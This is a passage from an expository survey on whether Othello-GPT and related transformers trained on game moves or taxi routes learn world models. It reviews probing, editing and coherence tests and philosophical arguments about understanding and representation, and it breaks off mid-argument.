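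Other writers define a world model as something that changes over time. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) requires an internal state that changes roughly as the real one does and from which a simple function gives the predictions. Cao and colleagues also consider change essential to a world model, so they looked for traces of the rules in Othello-GPT's activations. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and three kinds of violation from one another. The researchers also devised a measure that needs no labelled examples, based on how much the activations change from one turn to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

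The network's activations therefore carry information about whether a move broke the rules. But a network that had already computed the legal moves could detect an illegal move by checking it against them, without predicting its consequences. Cao and colleagues also leave open whether this information affects later predictions.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

Whether something counts as a world model can be a matter of degree. In *Language Models as World Models*, a lecture for a summer course, Jacob Andreas (2024) ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer and how much work the user must do to get the answers. His examples are models of the solar system. A map can show how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery can show when the next eclipse will come. To find out what would happen if Earth and Mars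 swapped places, a user would have to rebuild the orrery, but could simply change the starting conditions in a full physical simulation. The simulation takes more resources to run and is harder to set up. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell summarises an essay by Andreas that ranks a look-up table below the map.

Othello-GPT is more than a look-up table, since it handled games whose openings were missing from its training data. A user can find out which disc is on D4 with a probe, as with a map. The user can also add C4 to the list of moves and probe again to see what that move would do to D4, which is like turning the crank of an orrery. Editing the model's record of one disc to see which moves become legal goes a little beyond an orrery. But there is no obvious way to find out which moves would be legal if players could trap discs only along rows. Andreas places language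 models between maps and orreries.

Melanie Mitchell raises a different issue when she compares Othello-GPT with epicycles. Ptolemy's system could also predict where the planets would be, so it belongs near the orrery on Andreas's scale. Mitchell objects that it needed too many parts, but a scale based on the questions a model can answer reflects this only if the extra parts make more work for the user.

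### When training should produce a world model

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, define a world model much as the 2025 Harvard paper does, but also try to prove when a network will learn one. They assume that hidden variables z produce the data x. A representation Φ learns the world model if, for some suitably simple transformation T,

Φ(x) = T(z) for every possible z.

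Many sets of hidden variables can account for the same data equally well, so accurate predictions do not show that a network has found the right set. Zhang, Chen and Chen therefore assume that networks tend to learn simple solutions. They write all quantities as strings of 1s and −1s and every function as a sum of products of these values. They measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of values multiplied together in any product.

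For a single task, computing the hidden variables first is never simpler than the simplest direct solution. With many tasks, a network can compute the variables once and reuse them, which may be simpler overall. The main theorem shows that if tasks are drawn at random with some preference for simple functions of the hidden variables, the simplest solution recovers the true variables, apart from their order and signs, as the number of tasks grows without limit.

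This suggests why Othello-GPT might record the board, since it must judge whether each of 60 moves is legal from the same position. But the theorem does not cover Othello. It assumes that the data and the hidden variables determine each other, whereas many move lists lead to the same board. The proof also requires some tasks to consist only of reporting a hidden variable, and Othello-GPT never had to report a disc's colour. The authors conjecture that they could often drop this second requirement.

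The definition also depends on which variables count as the true ones. If they are "mine" and "yours", a linear transformation recovers them almost exactly. If they are the colours and the player to move, the network stores their product, which differs from them by more than a change of order or sign.

### The definitions compared

Vafa, Chang and colleagues define a world model by its states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. They then give a network a few examples of a new task whose answer depends only on the state. A network that has learned the world model should give the same answer for inputs that share a state, and should usually distinguish inputs in different states.

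| Source | What a world model requires | Does Othello-GPT meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg | A simple function reads the current state from the activations; further conditions exclude trivial cases | Yes, approximately, for the colours of discs |
| Zhang, Chen and Chen | The activations match the hidden variables up to a simple transformation | Nearly, if the variables are "mine" and "yours" |
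| *Emergent World Beliefs* | The internal state also changes as the real one does | Largely, since the record follows the board through the game |
| Andreas | No threshold; models differ in the questions they can answer | It works as a map, and as an orrery if the user adds moves |
| Melanie Mitchell | A compressed, causal model that can run simulations | She doubts it |
| Vafa and colleagues | New tasks reveal the same grouping of inputs into states | Probably not; a similar transformer did poorly |

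Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone adopted the first definition, because "approximately" doesn't specify how accurate the model must be. A probe that reads 99.6% of squares correctly makes about one mistake in every four boards. If the mistakes were independent, about 23% of boards would contain at least one, and a single wrong disc can change which moves are legal.

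## Whether near-perfect predictions can hide an incoherent world model

A network that almost always predicts a legal move might still lack a coherent model of the game. Vafa and colleagues argued this in 2024 and proposed tests of coherence that use only a network's predictions, not its activations. One version of Othello-GPT did very well on these tests and the other did very badly. Vafa and colleagues' best-known example of incoherence is the Manhattan taxi network, though other researchers disputed that conclusion in September 2026.

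### Why accuracy on the next move proves little

Vafa and colleagues study worlds that a finite automaton can describe, meaning worlds with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for how each input changes the state. A turnstile is a simple example, since a coin unlocks it and a person walking through locks it again. Othello also qualifies, with 60 possible inputs and a huge number of states, each consisting of a board and the player to move. Some inputs are illegal in some states.

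By their definition, a network recovers the automaton if, after any legal history, it can generate every legal sequence and no illegal ones. They prove that this is equivalent to perfect next-move prediction, which means giving some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal move after every legal history. The proof does not extend to almost perfect networks, which can be very far from recovering the automaton.

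Their example is a variant of the game Connect-4, played on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players take turns dropping a disc into any column that isn't full, and they carry on until the whole grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Only the number of discs in each column affects which moves are legal. Now take a model that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. It has no information about the board, but it can be wrong only when some column is full. Each column holds between 0 and 1,000 discs, so the share of positions with no full column is

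(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

The model's guess is therefore certain to be legal in over 99% of positions.

An untrained network does much worse on Othello, where its first choice is usually illegal. But the Connect-4 example illustrates a general limit of testing only the next move. Such a test can detect a difference between two states only if the difference affects that move. Suppose column 1 holds 990 discs on one board and 991 on another, and the boards are otherwise the same. The same sequences are legal on both for the next nine moves, but ten consecutive moves in column 1 would be legal only on the first.

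John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so a good test has to look more than one move ahead.

### The compression and distinction tests

The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. For example, these two Othello openings differ only in the order of two of Black's moves:

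- F4, D3, C6, D6, C5
- F4, D3, C5, D6, C6

In the first sequence, Black's C6 flips the disc on D5 along a diagonal, White's D6 flips it back, and Black's C5 flips it again along a column. In the second, Black flips D5 along the column first and the diagonal last. The final boards are identical, so White has the same six legal replies (B4, B6, F5, F6, G3 and G4) and all legal continuations are the same.

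For each pair of histories, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after one history, then checked whether it accepted every move in them after the other. They counted a move as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1%. A pair failed if the network rejected even one move, and the compression score is the average share of pairs that passed.

A network that treats all histories alike, such as the Connect-4 guesser, passes that test easily. The distinction test therefore uses histories that lead to different states. The researchers look for the shortest continuations that are legal after the first history but not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts only after the first history. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions between the two histories that are correct. The Connect-4 guesser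 makes no distinctions, so its recall is zero.

### Results for Othello and Manhattan

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues used the two networks that Li and colleagues had released. For Manhattan, they trained new networks on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N NW E". They used three kinds of routes: shortest routes, shortest routes under simulated traffic, and random walks.

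| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games, which most of the probing and editing results concern, passes the coherence test almost perfectly. It may well work by combining many local rules, but if so, the rules together still produce similar output for different move sequences that lead to the same position.

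The championship version's compression score of zero probably overstates its incoherence. A network that imitates good players gives many legal moves a probability near or below 1%, so a small shift in probability can turn an accepted move into a rejected one. The move history may also contain information about who is playing. If stronger players prefer one of two move orders to the same position, even an ideal predictor of human moves would make slightly different predictions after each.

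A second experiment avoids both problems. The researchers let the networks play, replaced some of their moves with other legal moves, and measured the share of games in which every move the network chose was legal. Without replacements, that share was 100% for both versions. When each move had a 1% chance of replacement, the championship version's share fell to 66%, although fewer than half of all 60-move games would contain a replacement. At 10%, it fell to 5%. The synthetic version's share never fell below 96%, even when the researchers replaced half its moves with the legal moves it had rated lowest. The championship version does seem to lack a reliable model of the game, which fits the earlier finding that the board could be recovered much less accurately from it with probes.

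The taxi networks did very well on ordinary measures. Their top-rated turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations in over 90% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between a new start and destination 97% of the time. But with a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The random-walk network did much better, with 74% of its routes still valid at a 75% chance of a random detour. That share was 51% when the detours were instead the legal turns it had rated lowest.

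The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors in otherwise correct routes.

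The random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 does not mean half of its map was wrong, because the test is strict. If each of the 30 continuations has about 50 turns, a pair passes only if the network accepts all 1,500 turns. If it rejected one turn in 2,000 at random, about half the pairs would fail. The score also depends on the threshold for accepting a turn. With a threshold of 0.01% instead of 1%, the network scored 0.79 on compression and still did almost perfectly on distinction. Its compression score fell to 0.16 at a threshold of 10%. The network scored 100% when tested only one turn ahead, so its problems appear only over longer stretches.

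### Seating puzzles for the language models of 2024

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models of the time on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. When the statements settled who sat where, the models answered correctly in 77% to 100% of cases.

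For the compression test, the researchers gave a model two sets of statements that allowed the same arrangements, and asked after each set whether a further statement was possible. Scores ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 to 0.53 for the larger of two Qwen 1.5 models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 on the compression test. On the distinction test, no model had a recall above 0.57.

Part of the gap may exist because working out what remains possible from incomplete information is harder than reading off a settled arrangement. All eight models are now well out of date, so their 2024 scores don't show how current models would perform.

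### What the taxi network contains

Behaviour alone can't show why a network makes errors. A driver with a bad map will make impossible turns, and so will a driver with a perfect map who is wrong about the car's location. The second driver's errors would not look random either, since each would be a sensible turn at some other intersection. The check with random errors therefore could not rule out that the network had an accurate map but the wrong location.

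Pierre Beckmann, Matthieu Queloz and André Freitas examined the random-walk network's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations recorded when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction representing that intersection. Using these directions, they could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

They then edited the network's record of the taxi's position. In a typical trial, the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the direction for its real intersection and added the direction for another intersection, also one move from the destination but on a different side. If the network used the record, its next turn should lead to the destination from the new intersection. It did in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used the directions for random intersections.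 The activations also contain information about how streets connect. Using the activations at one intersection, probes correctly identified where a given legal turn would lead in 89% of cases, even for intersections they had not been trained on.

The network's illegal turns may come from interference between its representations of different intersections. Its activations have 1,600 dimensions at each layer, but most of the variation among some 4,500 intersection directions lies in only 244 of them. The directions therefore overlap (researchers call this superposition), and activating one also partly activates others. Normally the true position stands out. When its signal is weak, interference can make the wrong intersection the most active, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true position.

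This happens mostly in situations that were rare in training. A typical random walk in the training data started 9 moves from its destination, but the pairs of points that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map were typically 32 moves apart. On such trips, the network has sometimes made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These positions make up only 0.1% of those in ordinary trips and 5.4% of those in the harder ones, but they account for 57% of the illegal turns.

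The compression test has the same weakness. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, both routes decoded to the correct intersection. The network represented both routes as leading to the same place, and the failures arose later, during long continuations. To confirm this, the researchers kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was at most 4 moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away, although both routes still decoded correctly.

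This is strong evidence against the claim that the random-walk network has an incoherent map. The evidence does not extend to the two networks trained on shortest routes, where the same method could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. A trained probe read the position from one of them much more often, but edits based on what it found usually failed to redirect the taxi. This is one reason the probe in the 2024 study made these networks look better than they were.

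Critics can also reply that an accurate map is of little use if the network loses track of its position on it. Vafa and colleagues care about this because they hope such networks might replace hand-built maps or help scientists learn something new. Their definition of recovery concerns which sequences a network can generate, so the random-walk network fails to meet it regardless of what its activations contain. Interference may not explain all of the failures. When Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of difficult rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, but success under detours rose only from 63% to 72%, and compression only from 0.52 to 0.69.

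Better training seems to improve reliability. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same random walks, but went through the data six times instead of once. With ordinary next-token prediction, 85% of routes were valid when the researchers replaced three quarters of the turns with random ones. This rose to 95% when they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that, on the shortest-route data, training networks to predict several moves at once improved compression and performance under detours.

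### How a network learns a new task

In 2025, Vafa and a partly different group of colleagues took another approach. Newton's laws predict where planets will be but also apply to new problems, so the researchers tested whether a network uses the right model of the world when it learns a new task from a few examples. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict gravitational forces. The formulas that best fitted its answers were nonsensical, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

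For Othello, researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on 100 labelled move lists. They repeated this 100 times with new labels and checked how closely the network's answers for other move lists followed the boards those moves produced. The openings they used were all rearrangements of the same ten moves, so a network could not succeed just by detecting that two lists contained the same moves.

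A transformer that had learned to predict legal Othello moves 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). An untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on move prediction had not led the network to use the board in new tasks.

Other results in the same paper suggest the opposite. When the researchers trained the networks on meaningful questions about the board, the transformer that had already learned to predict moves did much better than the one that started untrained.

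| Question | Trained on moves first | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Does Black have more discs on the edge squares? | 99.6% | 96.7% |

This advantage is hard to explain unless the network carried over information about the board. The random labels may partly explain the conflict. A network that records the board square by square can easily count discs, but it has no simple way to give unrelated answers for two boards that differ by a couple of discs. That could explain the poor score for telling boards apart, but not why the network often gave different answers for identical boards, which remains the stronger evidence in the critics' favour.

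Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling different boards apart when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. Four other types of network showed the same pattern. Next-token prediction would encourage this grouping, because boards with the same legal moves require the same immediate prediction.

In the taxi network, such grouping coexists with a more detailed model. For 91% of intersections, the direction representing the intersection in the network's activations is closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns, yet the network still distinguishes nearly all of them. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas think the grouping makes the network more reliable. If interference activates a wrong intersection with the same legal turns, the next turn is still legal, and the network can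 use its record of earlier positions to recover.

### Searching for histories that cause mistakes

Average scores on typical games can't show how a network would do against an opponent trying to make it fail. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal history. A single counterexample proves that a network is not sound, and the definition requires no probability threshold.

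Researchers trained 24 networks on chess games, some made up of random moves and some played by people or chess programs. They then tested the networks against an attacking program that made only legal moves. In its strongest form, the program chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Every network could be led to make an illegal move. Those trained on the largest sets of random, human and computer games chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests, yet the attack usually succeeded against most of the 24. One network trained on 16 million human games was more resistant. It made an illegal move in just under 40% of games, and in 86% when each game started with 60 random moves.

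Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that, in most cases, the board a probe reads from these networks has little or no causal influence on the predicted moves. Attacks designed to confuse the probe were weak. When the better-trained networks predicted an illegal move under such an attack, the move was usually illegal on the decoded board too, so the networks made the error even though the board information was mostly right.

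This does not carry over easily to Othello-GPT. The chess probes read the last layer, where a network may already have turned the board into scores for moves. Li and colleagues' probes of Othello-GPT were also less accurate at the last layer than at the one before, and the successful edits began in the middle layers. A failed attack is less direct evidence against causal influence than those edits are for it.

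Othello-GPT is not sound either, since it occasionally chose illegal moves in Garg's test on random games, where no one was trying to provoke errors. How often a determined opponent could cause such errors is unknown. In the 2024 study, the version trained on synthetic games still performed well when researchers replaced its moves with the legal ones it had rated lowest. But this attack was weak against the chess networks, where it was usually about as effective as playing random moves.

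## Whether tracking the board amounts to understanding

Even if Othello-GPT has a world model, it is unclear whether it understands anything, since an ordinary Othello program also tracks the board. Anyone who credits Othello-GPT with understanding therefore needs to explain what understanding is and why tracking the board is enough for it.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz give a detailed account of this sort. They start from the idea, shared by many philosophers of knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding according to what a network connects.

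| Kind | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Links the many ways a thing can appear through one internal representation | A direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
| State-of-the-world | Links such representations in the way that things are in fact linked | Othello-GPT |
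| Principled | Replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure that produces them | A small network that learned a kind of addition |

"Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models" calls Othello-GPT a clear instance of state-of-the-world understanding, in its dynamic form. A language model's link between Marie Curie and physics stays the same after training, but Othello-GPT's record of the board changes with each move. By the paper's definition, Othello-GPT probably has a little conceptual understanding too, because the same direction in its activations marks the current player's disc on D4 across a vast number of different move lists.

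Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. No variable in the climate model stands for the jet stream, but someone with the right background knowledge could find it in the model's numbers, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. They reply that a linear probe can read the board, so the network stores it in a tidy form, and that editing the stored board changes the predicted moves. They also projected the probe directions for all the squares onto two dimensions and saw the board's rows and columns.

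The evidence from this layout is provisional, as they acknowledge. Li and colleagues had seen a weaker version even with probes trained on random projections of the moves, and nobody has shown that the network uses the layout. Tidy storage and successful edits may not separate the two cases either. A jet stream is a band of fast wind, so a fairly simple calculation on a climate model's wind speeds can locate it. Shifting the band partway through a run would change the simulated weather accordingly. Either the climate model also has a modest kind of understanding, or these tests detect something necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

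Beckmann and Queloz also argue that Othello-GPT treats the squares as a connected system, which philosophers often regard as a mark of understanding. Their evidence is that the championship version's predictions depended on many squares besides those that made a move legal. But that version lacks a reliable record of the board, and the version with one showed no such pattern, so the two signs of understanding come from different networks.

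Their example of principled understanding is a one-layer network trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches it, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers who examined its workings found that it turned each number into a rotation around a circle and combined rotations using identities such as

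cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

One procedure had replaced a table of sums. A sum above 113 goes past the starting point of the circle, so no separate subtraction is needed.

Nobody has found anything comparable for disc colours in Othello-GPT. Beckmann and Queloz cite its local rules and clock neurons as part of a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which good methods and shortcuts work in parallel. They warn that people can't trust such a system as they would trust someone who understands a principle, because correct answers don't reveal which mechanism produced them.

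### The argument from look-up tables

Part of the case for understanding is an argument that language models don't just look up stored replies. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges for a match. Block meant it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can converse like a person. Blockhead would pass without being intelligent, so intelligence must depend on what happens inside a machine as well as on its behaviour. If language models work like Blockhead, their fluency is no evidence of understanding.

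*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses Othello-GPT as the first of two cases against this picture. Yetman points out that the parrots paper's description of language models as stitching sequences together could refer to their task, which is to continue a text in a probable way, or to their method, as drawing at random from a table of memorised combinations. Only the claim about method conflicts with the view that models use internal representations.

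A look-up table can return only what someone has put into it. A table built from training games without C5 openings would have had no entry for the C5 games that Othello-GPT handled. Even a table built from the full training set would lack most openings. The rules allow about 1.9 billion sequences of twelve opening moves, and 20 million games cover at most about 1% of them, so most new games would soon reach a sequence that isn't in the table.

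Yetman also considers a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs together. A translation table that compared pairs of letters could give *chaton* for "kitty" because the word resembles "kitten". Yetman answers that the groups are representations of features of the input. That is fair, but Yetman concedes a lot by it, since pairs of letters are very superficial features. The edits to Othello-GPT's record of the board are a better answer, because they change the model's predictions while the list of moves stays the same. A table that matches lists of moves, however loosely, would return the same result for the same list.

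Yetman doesn't think that behaviour alone can reveal a representation. If a driver reaches her children's school by a route she has never taken, she may have a map, but she may also have tried every road or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. On Yetman's account, an internal state R represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- R carries information about z.
- The system can exploit that information.
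- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly where z is concerned.
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

"Information" has its mathematical sense here. The information that two variables carry about each other is

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose that a disc is equally likely to be "mine" or "yours", which is one bit of uncertainty. A reading that is right 99.6% of the time leaves about 0.04 bits, so it carries about 0.96 bits of information.

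A system can carry information about something without representing it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* gives the example of someone throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Othello-GPT differs from the pond because it uses the information, as the edits show. The version trained on synthetic games also predicts legal moves robustly, so it has a good claim to meet all four conditions.

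Yetman takes no position on what language models represent, or on whether their representations amount to understanding. A pocket calculator isn't a Blockhead either, so showing that a system isn't one removes one reason for denying that it understands but doesn't establish that it does.

### The same structure in other games

Even a perfect match between Othello-GPT's record and the board would not show that the record is about the board, because it would match many other things equally well. The mathematician Max Newman raised the general problem in 1928 in a criticism of Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Take any n internal items with a relation R among them, and any n things in the world. Pair them off with a one-to-one map f, and define a relation S among the things in the world so that

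S(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds.

If any relation among things counts, then any large enough collection of things in the world has the same structure as a model's internal items. Someone who claims only that an internal state shares its structure with something outside is therefore claiming almost nothing beyond the existence of enough things outside. The 64 squares in Othello-GPT's record of the board could stand for 64 guests at a wedding, given a sufficiently contrived relation among the guests.

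Other alternatives are less contrived. In one game, two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9 without repeating any, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If you write the numbers in a square with the rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, the game is noughts and crosses, because the winning lines are exactly the triples that add up to 15. Lists of moves from the two games would be the same apart from the names, so nothing in a network trained on them could favour squares over numbers. Someone could disguise Othello similarly, using 64 coloured lamps and a list of which lamps count as a line.

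### Correspondences that a system exploits

Philosophers who base representation on shared structure usually also require that the system use the correspondence, in a way that explains its success at some task. A standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain, which are active when the rat is in particular locations. The connections between these cells mirror the distances between the locations, and in several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

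Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this theory to language models, drawing heavily on the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations within the structure. The shades of neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but they would fail this condition because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's shade. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the structure matches what it supposedly represents. Patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy by chance, but this would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

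The wedding guests, like the asteroids, are ruled out because they do nothing to explain how Othello-GPT finds legal moves. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) apply the same idea to Othello-GPT and conclude that it appears to be a paradigm case of a system with a minimal world model. They take the edits as evidence that the network is sensitive to its internal structure and depends on that structure matching the board.

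The theory requires sensitivity to relations, but editing the network's record of D4 most directly tests whether it uses that one record. Williams makes this criticism of a well-known study that edited facts in language models. The evidence from Othello-GPT is stronger, because a successful edit to D4 changes which moves the network predicts as legal on other squares in line with it. The network's processing therefore depends on the layout of the board, whether or not the geometry of its activations also reflects that layout.

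The lamps are harder to exclude than the guests, because a match with the lamps would explain the network's success just as well. Williams chooses between possible contents by looking at a system's history. A frog snaps at any small black flying object, but the habit survived because such objects were usually flies, so the frog makes a mistake when it catches something else. For a network, training takes the place of evolution. Millière and Buckner describe a way to look for this kind of mistake when a language model gets grammar wrong. Researchers check whether a probe reads the wrong value from the activations, correct that value, and see whether the error disappears. They could do the same with Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves.

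Text-trained models raise a further difficulty because next-token prediction rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków while most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" then fails if its task is to answer correctly, but succeeds if its task is to predict text. Further training on people's ratings can make accuracy part of the task. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, likewise argue that models with this further training are especially well placed to have internal states that refer to the world.

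Williams leaves open whether other models can represent more than text. A model might work out the facts as a step towards finding probable words, or it might rely on patterns among words that happen to match the facts. Researchers could test this by moving the model's activations closer to the true pairs of countries and capitals, or to the pairs that occur together most often, such as Australia and Sydney, and seeing which change improves its predictions more.

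In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues pushed two models' activations away from a city's true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams finds this suggestive but incomplete, because the researchers scored the answers by truth instead of probability and didn't test the rival explanation. In the abstract of the version published in *Mind & Language*, Williams calls content about the real world a "live empirical possibility" for text-based models, but says that establishing it requires ruling out more deflationary interpretations.

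That kind of experiment would be hard to carry out on Othello-GPT, because the state of the board and the patterns among moves almost completely determine each other. In the synthetic games, if k moves are legal, each has a probability of 1/k, so the board determines the probabilities. Conversely, the full set of legal continuations of a list of moves determines everything about the board that could affect later moves. It leaves open only the colours of discs that no longer matter to play, which include every disc once a game has ended. If probes could still read these colours accurately, the network would be recording more than a summary of what can come next, though perhaps only because it keeps applying its rules after they have stopped being useful.

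### Whether the board is just more form

Bender and Koller could argue that Othello-GPT is like their octopus, which learned patterns without meaning, because the list of moves determines the board. Like the board, the grammatical structure of a sentence is not stated explicitly but can be worked out from the sequence, and it still belongs to the form of the language. On this view, a network that tracks the board has learned the grammar of move lists. Millière and Buckner regard language models' representations of grammar in much the same way, as serving a purpose purely within language.

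The synthetic games strengthen this reply because they involved no physical board or discs. A computer program picked the moves and stored the board as values in its memory. If Othello-GPT's record is about anything beyond the lists, it is about the state of that program or of an abstract game. The lamp interpretation then no longer competes with the board interpretation, since people who played Othello with lamps would be playing the same abstract game. But nothing in the network's history would make its record about wooden squares and plastic discs in particular.

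A problem with the reply is that the board fits neither Bender and Koller's definition of form nor their definition of meaning. They define form as what people can observe, and nobody can observe the colour of the disc on D4 in a list of moves that never mentions D4. Meaning, for them, requires a communicative intent, which the board does not have. They could still claim that Othello-GPT learned only form if they widened "form" to include every hidden state that a sequence determines. But "only form" would then include a working model of whatever produced the data, so it would no longer be a reason to expect shallow processing.

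Other theories of meaning lead to different results. According to conceptual role semantics, which Millière and Buckner discuss, a symbol gets its meaning from its role in a system of inferences. Othello-GPT's record of D4 has roughly this kind of role, because it helps determine which moves the network predicts. Critics doubt that learned correlations amount to inferences. An influential version of the theory also required links to perception and action, which Othello-GPT lacks.

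Another group of theories holds that words refer through a chain of use that goes back to an original act of naming, so a model might inherit reference from the people who produced its data. If so, "D3" from the version trained on championship games might refer to a square because the players' "D3" did. But the same would be true of "D3" in a crude table of move frequencies compiled from those games, so the model's internal record of the board would make no difference to whether its "D3" refers.

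### What the crow does not know

Kenneth Li said that the crow in his parable might not know what makes a good move or that winning makes people happy. More synthetic games would not teach it either. In one variant of Othello, the player with fewer discs wins. The legal moves are the same in both games, so random play produces the same lists of moves, and a network trained on them cannot have learned which game they came from. A person who could reliably name legal moves but didn't know whether the aim was to gain discs or get rid of them would not understand Othello.

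The players in the championship games chose their moves to win, so the games do contain traces of that aim. A network that predicts these moves well must be sensitive to some of what makes a move good. But it can predict the moves of players who want to win without having any aim of its own.

Some cognitive scientists also expect a world model to support planning, by letting a system run through possible futures before it acts. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out several sequences of moves to find one that wins. Its predictions may come from a sophisticated learned response to the current board. Millière and Buckner also doubt that its world model is globally coherent, citing the study of local rules and the tests by Vafa and colleagues. That doubt seems too pessimistic about the version trained on synthetic games, which did almost perfectly on those tests.

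### What experiments can settle

If understanding a situation means keeping an accurate record of it as it changes and using that record, the version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games understands the state of the board. An ordinary Othello program meets this modest standard at least as well. Someone who finds it absurd to say that such a program understands the board could also require that the system have learned from data how to keep the record, but would then need to explain why learning it matters.

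Othello-GPT has not met the more demanding notions of understanding. Nobody has found a general procedure for flipping discs inside it, shown that it could adapt to an unfamiliar version of the game, or found evidence that it plans. Experiments could reveal any of these abilities in another network, so critics who rely on their absence should be prepared to change their minds.

No experiment of this kind could show that Othello-GPT means something by "D3" if meaning requires an intention to communicate. Cojocariu (2026) goes further in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, arguing that the connection between symbols and the world, if it is real, is not a linguistic relation, and that any attempt to specify it produces only another description. Even Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think that language models can have states that refer to the world, say that such states are probably not enough for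 understanding.

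## What a model of game moves can show about a model of text

Most people who cite Othello-GPT care about models that learned from text, and they draw two conclusions from it. The first, the existence claim, is that next-token prediction can produce a world model, so anyone who calls this impossible in principle is wrong. The second is the generalising claim that text-trained models therefore have world models too.

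### One example and a general claim

If Othello-GPT has a world model in the sense that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg defined in 2025, then this one example is enough to show that prediction alone can produce a world model, even if other networks don't develop one.

The generalising claim is an argument by analogy. Its strength depends on how surprising the Othello result would be if text-trained models had no world models. Let H be the hypothesis that they do have them, and E the finding that Othello-GPT has one. By Bayes' rule,

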